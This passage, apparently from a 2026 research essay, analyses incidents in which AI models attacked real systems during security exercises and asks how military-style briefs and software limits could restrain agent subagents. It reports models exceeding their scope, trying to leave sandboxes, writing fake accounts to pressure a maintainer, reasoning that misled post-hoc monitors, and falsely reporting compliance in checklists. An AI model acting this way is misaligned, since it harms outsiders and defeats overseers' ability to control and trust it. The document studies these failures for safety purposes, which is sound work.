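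That comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies the question directly and nobody had asked the original. But they also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this possibility in up to 88 percent of answers soon after it settled on its plan, and almost never by the time it published the software. Asking the question therefore cannot explain the whole difference, and the model's own history seems to have influenced its answers.

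In another experiment, researchers edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of replays, with or without those signs. Only stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and in 22 percent of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

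This last result is consistent with part of the July explanation. Mythos 5 changed course when a true statement left no room for interpretation, so the false one in its brief probably mattered, but it wasn't enough on its own to produce hours of attacks despite contrary evidence. The false statement explains very little of Opus 4.7's behavior, because that model had identified the company as real.

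In a separate case, the brief was incomplete but apparently not false. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran one security exercise 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately connected the models to the internet and, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), had not told them to avoid using it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the exercise in nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

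### Replays with a different text

In most of its experiments, Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen point, added or changed some text, and had the model continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another Claude model simulated the outside systems' responses. Language models also classified most of the results, so the company trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

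Researchers replayed runs in which Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Near those actions, they inserted a message saying that only the systems and accounts named in the task were in scope and that the model must not touch any others. Joint military doctrine calls this kind of prohibition a restraint. Without the message, Mythos 5 never stopped. When the message was the last thing in the context window, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays. That rate fell to 55 percent when one turn of the model's own activity followed the message, 45 percent after two turns and 40 percent after three.

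Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It is much faster than the gradual loss of prohibitions that Gamage measured over 25 turns, and the cause may be different, since three turns add little text to a very long transcript. The turns were part of an attack already under way, and each one may have made the next seem more normal. A statement of scope in the original brief would have come before any such momentum built up. But Mythos 5's session lasted 1,881 actions, and nobody has measured how much influence such a statement keeps over that many actions.

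The research model's brief did not tell it what to do if the exercise broke down. Researchers added an instruction saying that it could use a command to end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model then abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. When the researchers started from a later point, where the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns in 40 percent of replays.

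In the original run, the research model recognised a real company and stopped. In July Anthropic presented this as an encouraging sign about its newest model. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have needed about 120 more actions to reach an even chance of stopping. Its decisions may well not be independent, in which case it could have gone on much longer.

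An agent that is allowed to give up a task might do so to avoid difficult work. Anthropic did not report how often this permission would lead the model to give up a task it could still finish.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so the researchers gave it more clues about whether it had permission. The table gives the share of replays in which it acted against the company's system.

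| Text added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by changing data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
| A note from the operator of the exercise prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made practically no difference, while the notice almost eliminated the more serious actions. The prohibition's source may have mattered as well as its content. Hacking exercises contain barriers for the agent to get past, and an agent may treat a notice on the target as one more. The operator's note came from the side that had set the task, but it was also more forceful than the notice, so the experiment does not separate the effect of its source from that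 of its force.

Without being asked, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5 percent of replays. Asked directly whether it was authorised, it answered yes 75 percent of the time. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The second question was leading, but it also required the model to name a source for the authorisation, which it could not do.

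Questions were far less effective with Mythos 5. When it wrote that there was some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the statement in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent.

### Supervisors who read the agent's reasoning

Mythos 5's explanations could also mislead a supervisor. Anthropic tested a monitoring program, built around another language model, that reviews transcripts afterward. It flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcripts, the program flagged about half of the actions.

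Removing the reasoning does not work in every case. The same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote that it had caused harm, which was hard to see from its actions alone. Based on UK AISI's incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers treat harmful actions as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated.

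A second program, which checks actions before they happen, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the research model's. In a few replays with this program, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried a slightly different action and was blocked again.

### What a better brief could have prevented

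If the July explanation is right, a better brief needs a true statement about the internet and a list of the systems in scope. Anthropic thought it likely that a prompt with a clear scope would have kept the models off the internet. This is plausible for Opus 4.7, whose attack depended on assuming that the real company was in scope. The most direct test would be to rerun an incident from the beginning with an accurate brief, which Anthropic has not reported doing.

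The later explanation suggests that an accurate brief would help but might not be enough, because a model looking for reasons to continue can reinterpret a limit as easily as evidence. In one of Anthropic's simulations, a model argued that publishing software in a public library did not count as attacking the library. A brief for such a model would have to name forbidden actions as well as forbidden targets, and someone would have to restate the limits shortly before the actions they govern. The brief should also tell the model what to do when the task becomes impossible. In three of the four incidents, the model had lost its target or failed to get what it needed from the target, and only Opus 4.6 had been given a way to stop.

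The brief also left out the purpose of the exercise, a third omission that neither explanation addresses. The exercise existed to measure the model's skill in a closed environment, so the flag had no value in itself. An agent told this could infer that a flag taken from a stranger's server would be worthless to the people who set the task. The published experiments did not test a brief that explained this purpose.

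Anthropic's later simulations come closer to testing how agents treat a stated scope. A program simulated the surrounding world, and some exercises could be solved only by going outside the scope. The first column below gives the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system. The second gives the share of runs in which the model tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in. Those runs used different tasks, mostly ordinary software work.

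| Model | Severely harmful action in an exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A stated scope did not reliably restrain any of these models. The rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the program that ran the exercises was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

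Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, as the company emphasises, but in the exercises Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an outlier than the low point before a steady improvement. The sandbox figures show a clearer trend. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company also found a lower tendency to escape in its November model.

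Training may explain part of the outlier. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without some early exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. It now considers this a mistake. In later tests, a version trained with more of these exercises, a change that the writer of a brief cannot make, showed less biased reasoning. Its median score was 2, against 4 for the released model, on a ten-point scale where 1 is best.

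The problem occurs in more than one company's models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than two of its predecessors did.

### METR's investigation

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents. Anthropic announced an initial term of eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. It promised METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as staff do.

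METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. Its October paper, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was a separate and lighter piece of work based only on the risk report.

The figures on the four incidents therefore all come from the company whose models caused them. To its credit, Anthropic published results that reflect badly on it and withdrew an explanation more favourable to itself. The closest thing to an outside check is Järviniemi and colleagues' work on the British case. In their simulations, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated, and often attacked even when it said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

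## Which military practices transfer to briefing intrusion agents?

Officers routinely write orders for subordinates who will be out of reach when the plan no longer fits the situation. Nichols, an Air Force cyber officer who wants to extend mission command to AI agents, makes the strongest case that this skill transfers to briefing them. He argues that software that plans, chooses its own steps and tasks further agents needs a commander, but that the Pentagon treats agents as tools to "use". The commander would give the agents an intent, set abort criteria and escalation thresholds beforehand, and be accountable for all the risk, since nobody can punish an agent. He contrasts such orders with the faulty prompts in Anthropic's exercises.

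Nichols also wants agents to qualify on the tasks they will perform, because overall scores don't reveal unexpected weaknesses. Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours in six attempts out of six, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols proposes a one-year pilot in which about six officers each command a unit of agents on real missions, beginning with intelligence and cyber operations. Ten people would staff each unit, including a lawyer and an officer who certifies the models.

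His evidence comes from a hobby project. Since 2023 he has run agents in his basement, now dozens of them on six graphics cards and a stack of small computers, to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. He reports that he failed to convey his intent at first but eventually learned how by refining his orders. This suggests that agents can do useful work from such orders. It doesn't show how often agents exceed their orders, because he gives no failure rates and no comparison with agents that received ordinary instructions, and he admits that nobody else audits him. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) uses an imagined mission to illustrate how mission command could apply to uncrewed ground vehicles, so it doesn't test the idea either.

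Experiments on individual practices are more informative. None tested an orchestrator briefing subagents for an intrusion, so "transfers" in the table means only that a practice worked with agents in some comparable setting.

| Military practice | Verdict | What agents need in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the purpose with the task | Untested | A scope that holds even when the purpose seems to justify more |
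| Copying limits word for word from the top | Transfers | Limits phrased as commands |
| Letting each level narrow authority but never widen it | Transfers with changes | Software outside the model that enforces it |
| Backbrief | Untested in its useful form | A plan that somebody compares with the limits |
| Conditions for stopping and reporting | Transfers with changes | Explicit conditions and a working exit |
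| Repeating limits during the operation | Transfers with changes | Reminders immediately before risky actions |
| Direct checks on the lowest level | Transfers | Access to the record of actions |
| Qualification on real tasks | Transfers with changes | A new test whenever the model or its instructions change |

### Purpose and limits in the brief

Designers of agent software already ask for something close to a military order. Ding and colleagues' instructions for main agents call for a self-contained brief with the motivation, background, scope, limits and acceptance criteria. A checklist in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) includes most of the same items and adds when to stop and report uncertainty, but it leaves out the purpose.

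Whether a stated purpose improves an agent's decisions is an open question. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes clarity of intent in its definition of delegation. *Think Before You Act* (2026) argues that every rule for an agent should come with its reason, drawing on research showing that people comply more consistently with rules they understand. Nobody seems to have given agents a plan that has failed, the situation Shattuck's company commanders faced, and compared those that knew the purpose with those that did not. Stating a purpose could also do harm, because an agent looking for another way to achieve it may look outside its scope.

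Some reasons make agents less likely to follow a rule. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental rule covered large purchases, and certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt stated that the rule required certified suppliers, ten of the models obeyed every time. Adding that audits were unlikely and the fine was small cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100 to 34 percent and Gemma 4's from 100 to 48 percent, while five models stayed at 100. The models that complied less apparently treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule. A brief can therefore explain why a server is off limits, but should probably not discuss the odds of getting caught.

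Wording also affected compliance, which ranged from 19 to 100 percent when the prompt only reported that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. This wording left out the direct command, but it also gave the buyer less detail about what to do, so the missing detail may explain part of the drop. An orchestrator can easily lose both the command and the detail when it paraphrases a limit.

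Sun and colleagues found in their handoff experiment that copying avoids this. They also repaired weakened handoffs while leaving out one of the restraint's four parts at a time. Agents took the forbidden action in 7.0 percent of runs when the repair left out the order to stop, but never when it left out one of the other three parts: the unmet condition, the responsible person or the permitted alternative. An orchestrator that has to shorten a restraint should therefore cut the words "do not" last.

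Copying a rule into a briefing helps less when the rule is hard to apply. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that putting a strategy rule into the prompts of models playing poker did not reliably make them follow it. That rule depended on estimates of the chance of winning, whereas a ban on one named server needs no calculation. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter alternative to copying, in which messages between agents can only refer to registered facts. If a limit is registered this way, the recipient looks it up directly, so an orchestrator cannot reword it.

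### Authority that can only shrink

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, turns the military rule against loosening a superior's limits into a calculation that software performs each time one agent delegates to another. A scope S has four parts: the resources R an agent may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X it must not take. The subagent's scope comes from the sender's scope S₁ and the scope S₂ that the subagent's role allows:

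S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The subagent keeps only the permissions that appear in both the orchestrator's scope and its own role's scope (∩), and inherits the prohibitions that appear in either (∪). Suppose the orchestrator may read and write on twelve systems, and the subagent's role allows it to read on five, four of which are among the twelve. The subagent may then read on those four. It cannot regain permissions by briefing another subagent, because the same rule applies to each new briefing. The forbidden combinations cover actions that are harmless separately, such as reading confidential files and sending messages to outsiders.

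Muruaga tested the software by inserting a malicious action after the model's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether the model would have resisted. In one set of tests, data theft succeeded in 75 to 100 percent of cases without the software and in none with it. Also comparing each action with a list of what the task needs cut destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 percent. Such software cannot tell whether a permitted action is wise, and it does not check the details of individual commands. But an enforced list of permitted systems would have kept Opus 4.7 away from the real company it attacked, regardless of whether the model thought it had permission.

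Without enforcement, text that widens an agent's authority can be very effective. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) studied agents in group chats where a bystander tried to revive a cancelled promise without the right to do so. Qwen3.5-9B immediately carried out the promise in 83 percent of runs. A policy on who may change a promise made models consult the right person much more often.

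*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) examined summaries that agents write for their successors. Some contained an invented restriction, such as requiring approval to publish release notes when none was needed. In the main test, removing the invented restrictions made no clear difference. The successor asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the restrictions and 119 without them. In a separate check, the researchers planted a false approval in the summaries. The successor took the action it seemed to permit in 53 of 142 runs, but in only 1 after the researchers neutralised the approval. False approvals look considerably more dangerous than invented restrictions, which is a good reason to enforce the downward rule in software and leave agents free to add restrictions.

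### What an agent's backbrief is worth

A language model is extremely good at repeating a superior's words. Several experiments have checked whether agents then do as they said.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. A separate model rated every answer a strong commitment to the rules. The models then received a workplace scenario and pushback against their decision. With their standard instructions, they broke the rule in 2.9, 5.5 and 6.2 percent of runs. Most of the promises held, but because all of them were rated strong, they didn't show which model was more likely to break the rule. Because the question came before the scenario, it resembled a confirmation brief more than a backbrief.

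*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested restatement more directly. Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed limits, such as a maximum budget, while a simulated user kept asking for something more novel or elaborate. After each of the first five turns, the researcher asked the model to restate the limits. The models did so almost perfectly, yet the share of final proposals that did not fully respect every limit ranged from 7.9 percent for GPT-5.4 to 93.4 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of these proposals stretched a limit rather than breaking it outright. A second automated judge gave higher figures for every model. Human raters found outright violations in 36.6 percent of the proposals written under pressure and in 7.7 percent of those written in a single step.

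A model can agree to an instruction about method and then never follow it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to open files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, agreed in all ten sessions and took a shortcut in all ten. Removing the tools that made the shortcut possible raised compliance from 0 to about 75 percent across the models tested. Compliance was 97 percent for instructions to keep an audit trail, so following one instruction is weak evidence that a model will follow another.

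*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation, based on experiments with three open-weight models. The researchers changed the models' internal activity to push their judgement of a forbidden action towards "block". At the standard strength, this shifted the models' preference among actions at most 3.6 percent as much as intervening on the preference directly. Judging an action and choosing it seem to depend on partly separate processes, at least in these models. The study scored preferences among listed actions and did not let agents carry them out.

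*Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things their set-up gives them no means of doing. A subagent with no channel to the duty officer might still promise to call if anything goes wrong.

A more demanding kind of backbrief, in which the subordinate presents a plan, may still be useful. In Kruthof's experiment the violations were in the proposals, so comparing each proposal with the limits could have caught many of them, while asking only for a restatement would have caught none. An orchestrator or a person should therefore ask a subagent what it intends to do, and what it would do if the only way forward crossed a limit. Whether agents then keep to an acceptable plan during an intrusion is untested.

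### When to stop, ask and repeat

An agent's own judgement is a poor guide to when it should stop and ask. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models everyday tasks such as clearing out a downloads folder. Every model asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate was 4.2 percent when acting and 47.5 percent when judging. The two settings differed in several respects, so the cause is unclear. But when a written rule determined whether to act or ask, the three models tested chose correctly at least 97 percent of the time.

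A brief should therefore list its stopping conditions. *RobotUse* (2026), a paper on robots, gives a general condition that would suit many subagents, which is to return when the subgoal is complete or when progress would require reconsidering the subgoal or its limits. The exit mechanism also has to work, as Opus 4.6's did not, and agents should not be penalized for using it.

Agents that ask also seem to overstep less. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in several configurations. The agents exceeded their authority in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 percent of the others. They appear to have consulted the user in roughly a third of runs. Asking may not have caused the difference, because tasks that prompt a question may also have clearer limits. The simulated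 user was also an ideal superior who always refused proposals outside the agent's authority. Having the models reason for longer made practically no difference.

The superior's answer needs some care, because "yes" does not answer a question such as "now or after 1600?" When Pochampally replied to every question with a plain approval, agents went ahead after 97.5 percent of simple requests for permission but after only a third of questions about timing.

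Reminders work better for some models than for others. In Kruthof's study, going back over the limits twice reduced the share of non-compliant proposals from 55.4 to 36.0 percent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4 to 92.1 percent for Llama. Timing also matters, because a statement of scope quickly lost its effect on Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays. A daily reminder may be enough for a battalion, but software would have to remind an agent of the restraint just before each risky action. It is not known whether the twentieth reminder would work as well as the first.

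### Checking actions and qualifying agents

An agent's software can record every action it takes, so a person or a separate program can inspect the lowest level at any time without sending an observer. Shin had nine people judge from agents' written replies alone whether the agents had followed the prescribed method. The judges identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had complied, although the action logs showed whether it had.

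Agents' reports on their own compliance are no substitute for checking their work. Kruthof examined 229 limits that five commercial models had stretched or broken and then listed in their closing checklists. The models marked 223 of them as met and flagged none as a problem.

Nichols's idea of qualification faces a different difficulty. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that test results do not justify broad claims about how AI agents will behave once fielded, partly because agents accumulate memory and may add tools or subagents after certification. Test results can still support narrower claims, such as those about a bounded type of mission, provided that the claims expire and somebody is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

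Changing the model can also invalidate a qualification. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the same role description and record of past decisions raised Gemma's compliance from 91.2 to 97.1 percent but made no clear difference to the other two models. Nichols wants units to retest after changing models and to keep records of model versions, orders and the agents' own taskings. This is sensible, though a unit that updates its models every few weeks would spend a lot of time testing.

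### One order on a training range

In an invented example, an instructor runs an exercise on a closed training range, where trainees defend a made-up company's network and an orchestrator plays the intruder. Server RS-1 holds a test record. The backup server BK-2 is on List A, the usual list of permitted systems, but another class is using it that day. The orchestrator gives a subagent the first part of the job, finding out which systems can connect to RS-1.

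| Part | Instructor's order | Lossy brief | Better brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether the trainees notice an intruder in time. | None | Another subagent will later read the test record on RS-1, so that the instructor can see whether the trainees notice an intruder. A result from outside List A is worthless. |
| Task | Read the test record on RS-1 between 1400 and 1600. | Find a way to RS-1 as fast as possible. | By 1430, list the systems that can connect to RS-1. |
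| Restraint | Touch only the twelve systems on List A. Do not connect to BK-2 today. Only the duty instructor may lift these limits. | Try not to disturb the backups. The range is sealed, so anything you can reach is part of the exercise. | Touch only the twelve systems on List A. Do not connect to BK-2 today. Only the duty instructor may lift these limits. Do not log in to RS-1. |
| Stopping condition | Stop and tell the duty instructor if RS-1 goes down or a system outside List A answers. | Report when you have a route. | Stop and tell the duty instructor if RS-1 goes down or a system outside List A answers. Reporting this counts as finishing the task. |

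The lossy brief turns the ban on BK-2 into advice and drops List A, though it reads like a competent instruction and a subagent could complete it without difficulty. It also adds an inference the instructor never made, that anything within reach is a permitted target, which is close to what Opus 4.7 concluded about the real company. Its only condition for reporting is success, so a subagent that cannot find RS-1 has no instruction except to keep looking.

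The better brief copies both limits and adds a narrower one that fits the subagent's part. The range's software should enforce the same limits by giving the subagent access to eleven systems, excluding BK-2, and no permission to log in to RS-1. Before the subagent starts, the orchestrator can ask it what it will do if the only route to RS-1 runs through BK-2. The right answer is that it will report that no permitted route exists. Afterwards, the instructor can search the log for attempted connections to BK-2, which would reveal a breach even if the subagent's report didn't mention one.

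### Longer briefs, more questions, slower work

The better brief has 92 words and the lossy one 35. The extra length hardly matters for a single subagent, but restraints accumulate as each level adds its own. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that language models tend to lose track of a task over longer contexts. Ding and colleagues therefore ask for briefs that are complete but concise. Letting the orchestrator decide which limits are relevant would bring back the original problem. A safer compromise is for people to mark a few restraints that every brief must repeat, and for software to enforce the rest.

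Interruptions are probably the larger drawback. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes under-escalation, where an agent goes ahead when it should have asked, from over-escalation, where it asks when it clearly could have acted. Both are common. In Pochampally's main test, models held back in 19 to 29 percent of cases where most human annotators would have acted. If Mythos 5 had asked one question per hundred actions in its session of 1,881 actions, it would have asked about 19 questions. At ten minutes per answer, it would have waited about three hours, and an opening in a network may not last that long.

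Enforcement also lowers the success rate. Muruaga's software needed about a quarter of a millisecond per decision, but agents completed fewer of their legitimate tasks, by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. That loss seems acceptable for an operation that took officials weeks to approve and in which the wrong server might belong to a hospital. It is harder to accept for a team trying to cut off an attack in progress. Such a team would do better to agree on its list of systems and stopping conditions before the attack begins.

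## Where does the comparison between subordinates and subagents fail?

Military orders are short because officers have little time to read them and soldiers can remember only so much. Software has neither problem, since it can give every subagent a full copy of the order almost instantly. If full copies work, agents have little use for much of the procedure armies developed for rewriting orders. Subagents also differ from soldiers in what they have in common, in whether anyone can punish them, and in how many outsiders their initiative can affect.

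### A full copy of the order for every subagent

Some tools already offer full copies of the main agent's context. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* distinguishes an ordinary subagent, which starts fresh, from a "fork", which inherits everything in the main agent's context window.

More text does not always help, however. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways of briefing subagents on 50 questions that required searching and reasoning. The system got 86 percent right when subagents received only the task, 84 percent when they inherited everything and 96 percent when the orchestrator selected what to pass on. But the paper's separate results for easy, medium and hard questions imply totals of 84, 84 and 92 percent, so selection may have added only four correct answers. That difference could be due to chance, and the experiment measured whether the system completed the task, not whether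 subagents obeyed limits.

Gamage's experiment on prohibitions is more relevant to limits. In one version, the software added about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) describing twenty cloud-computing tools to the context window. At the fifth turn, this cut Mistral's compliance with the ban on bullet points from 73 to 50 percent, and Qwen's from 60 to 10 percent. For two other models, Gamage also tried descriptions of similar length with no cloud or security content, and these reduced compliance much less. Most of an order is meaningful text about the operation, so it might distract a subagent from the limits more than unrelated text of the same length would.

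*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) comes closest to a test of full orders. It gave agents binding company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages and graded them on both required and prohibited actions. The best system passed 36.2 percent of trials, and most leading systems passed fewer than 25 percent. Agents often let an immediate request override the handbook, or falsely claimed to have complied. The tasks were also hard, so the handbooks' length probably accounts for only part of the failures.

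*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It tested nine mostly older models on tasks of up to 32 steps, such as tracking account balances. Trimming the history made success fall faster as the number of steps increased, and Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes failure, not the length of the text. But trimming may have removed intermediate work that the models still needed, and none of the tasks tested whether a model obeyed a prohibition.

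A compromise is to shorten everything except the limits. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) tested this in simulated jobs such as sorting email and releasing software. Partway through, the software replaced each agent's history with a summary. A forbidden action then became possible, although the agent could still finish the job in a permitted way. In these fairly simple simulations, agents took the forbidden action in 87 percent of runs when the summary left out the limits and in none when it kept them.

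*Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) proposes keeping the limit outside the conversation. Its planning tools store an obstacle's position there and check each route before the robot's arm moves, so the limit holds however long the conversation gets.

Rewriting an order, rather than copying it, may also help an officer understand it. *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) argues that commanders and staffs repeat and reformulate ideas partly to understand them, and that new technology often replaces these habits. A company commander who has to restate the mission may find a gap in his or her understanding. Nobody has shown that agents benefit in the same way. The models in Kruthof's study restated their limits almost perfectly and then stretched them, so an agent would probably lose less than an officer by skipping the restatement.

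### Shared weights and separate contexts

Officers use shared training and culture to fill the gaps in a short order, which Pigeau and McCann describe as implicit intent. Subagents have no regiment or staff college in common, but those that run on the same model share its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a given text. In this respect they have more in common than any two officers. McDowell and colleagues credit Moltke with developing officers so interchangeable that they could predict one another's actions without communicating, and copies of one model look like an extreme case of what he wanted.

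An orchestrator and a subagent with the same weights may still assess a situation differently because their context windows differ. When Anthropic directly asked fresh copies of Mythos 5 about the results of the original's attack, the copies judged most of them likely to be real, which the original had rarely done.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests systems that build software, describes orchestrators that failed to pass on domain rules, test conditions or answers they had received from the people who wanted the software, although they had been instructed to include relevant context. Researchers could trace each missing field name to one of three causes: the orchestrator never obtained it, obtained it but did not pass it on, or passed it on to a subagent that still got it wrong. Because nobody can search an officer's memory, an army inquiry can seldom separate these causes as clearly.

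Shared weights do not produce trust either. In Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment, an orchestrator overruled a correct publication date from another copy of itself, even though its instructions described that copy as a specialist in factual questions. *Meaningful Human Command* otherwise favours applying mission command to machines, but concedes that mutual trust does not apply to them, since a machine cannot trust its commander even if the commander becomes confident in it.

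### When every copy makes the same mistake

If one subagent misreads a restraint, other copies of the model may well misread it too. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much ten agents running on a small open model repeated one another's errors. The agents bet on which of two answers to a factual question was correct. The researchers then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent forecasters the group was worth:

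N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. The measured correlation was 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents hardly helps, because the value cannot exceed 1/ρ, also about 1.4. Groups of forty agents did no better than groups of five.

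An orchestrator that asks a second copy to check the first one's reading of an order may therefore gain little. Mixing two model families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which made ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered it from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In one pair of otherwise similar models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

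The experiment had no human group, so it can't show that officers' errors vary more. Errors also show some correlation across different companies' models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These figures need careful reading, because each error is the forecast minus the actual outcome, and a surprising outcome makes almost all forecasters miss in the same direction, including people who have never met. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the more general point that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models.

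Officers differ in experience, tiredness and what they can see, so their errors probably vary more than those of identical copies of a model with nearly identical briefs. People can still fail together when they receive the same bad order, as soldiers of two companies did at My Lai. Hugh Thompson recognised the massacre partly because he saw it from a helicopter and had not heard Medina's briefing. A useful check on subagents would likewise come from a different model or from different evidence, such as the action log.

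### Refusing an unlawful order

Soldiers must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful. American military courts ask whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known the order was illegal. Lieutenant William Calley, a platoon leader in C Company at My Lai, claimed he had followed Medina's orders, but a court-martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least 22 civilians.

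This rule depends on what a soldier can see. A soldier can recognise that shooting unarmed villagers is a crime without knowing the purpose of the operation. In a network, deleting a file from a hospital's server may look much like deleting one from a militant group's server, and a subagent whose brief omits the purpose and the server's owner cannot tell a lawful instruction from an unlawful one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-sponsored group had used its models for espionage, partly by hiding the purpose and splitting the work into tasks that looked innocent.

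Stating the purpose in every brief and training models to refuse harmful work are only partial remedies. Whoever writes the brief can lie about the purpose, and an instruction to decline harmful requests only slightly reduced the harmful work that DeepSeek's subagents carried out.

Remote human subordinates face some of the same difficulty. The gunship crew at Kunduz could not tell from the air that they were firing on a hospital, and crews who attack coordinates generally depend on others to check the law and the intelligence. For subagents, too, the main legal check has to be made by someone who knows the purpose and can verify the target, normally the people who authorise the operation. But a soldier can question an order or report it outside the chain of command, as Thompson and Ridenhour did, while a subagent usually reports only to the orchestrator that briefed it, unless its designers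 have given it a way to reach a person.

### Punishment and command responsibility

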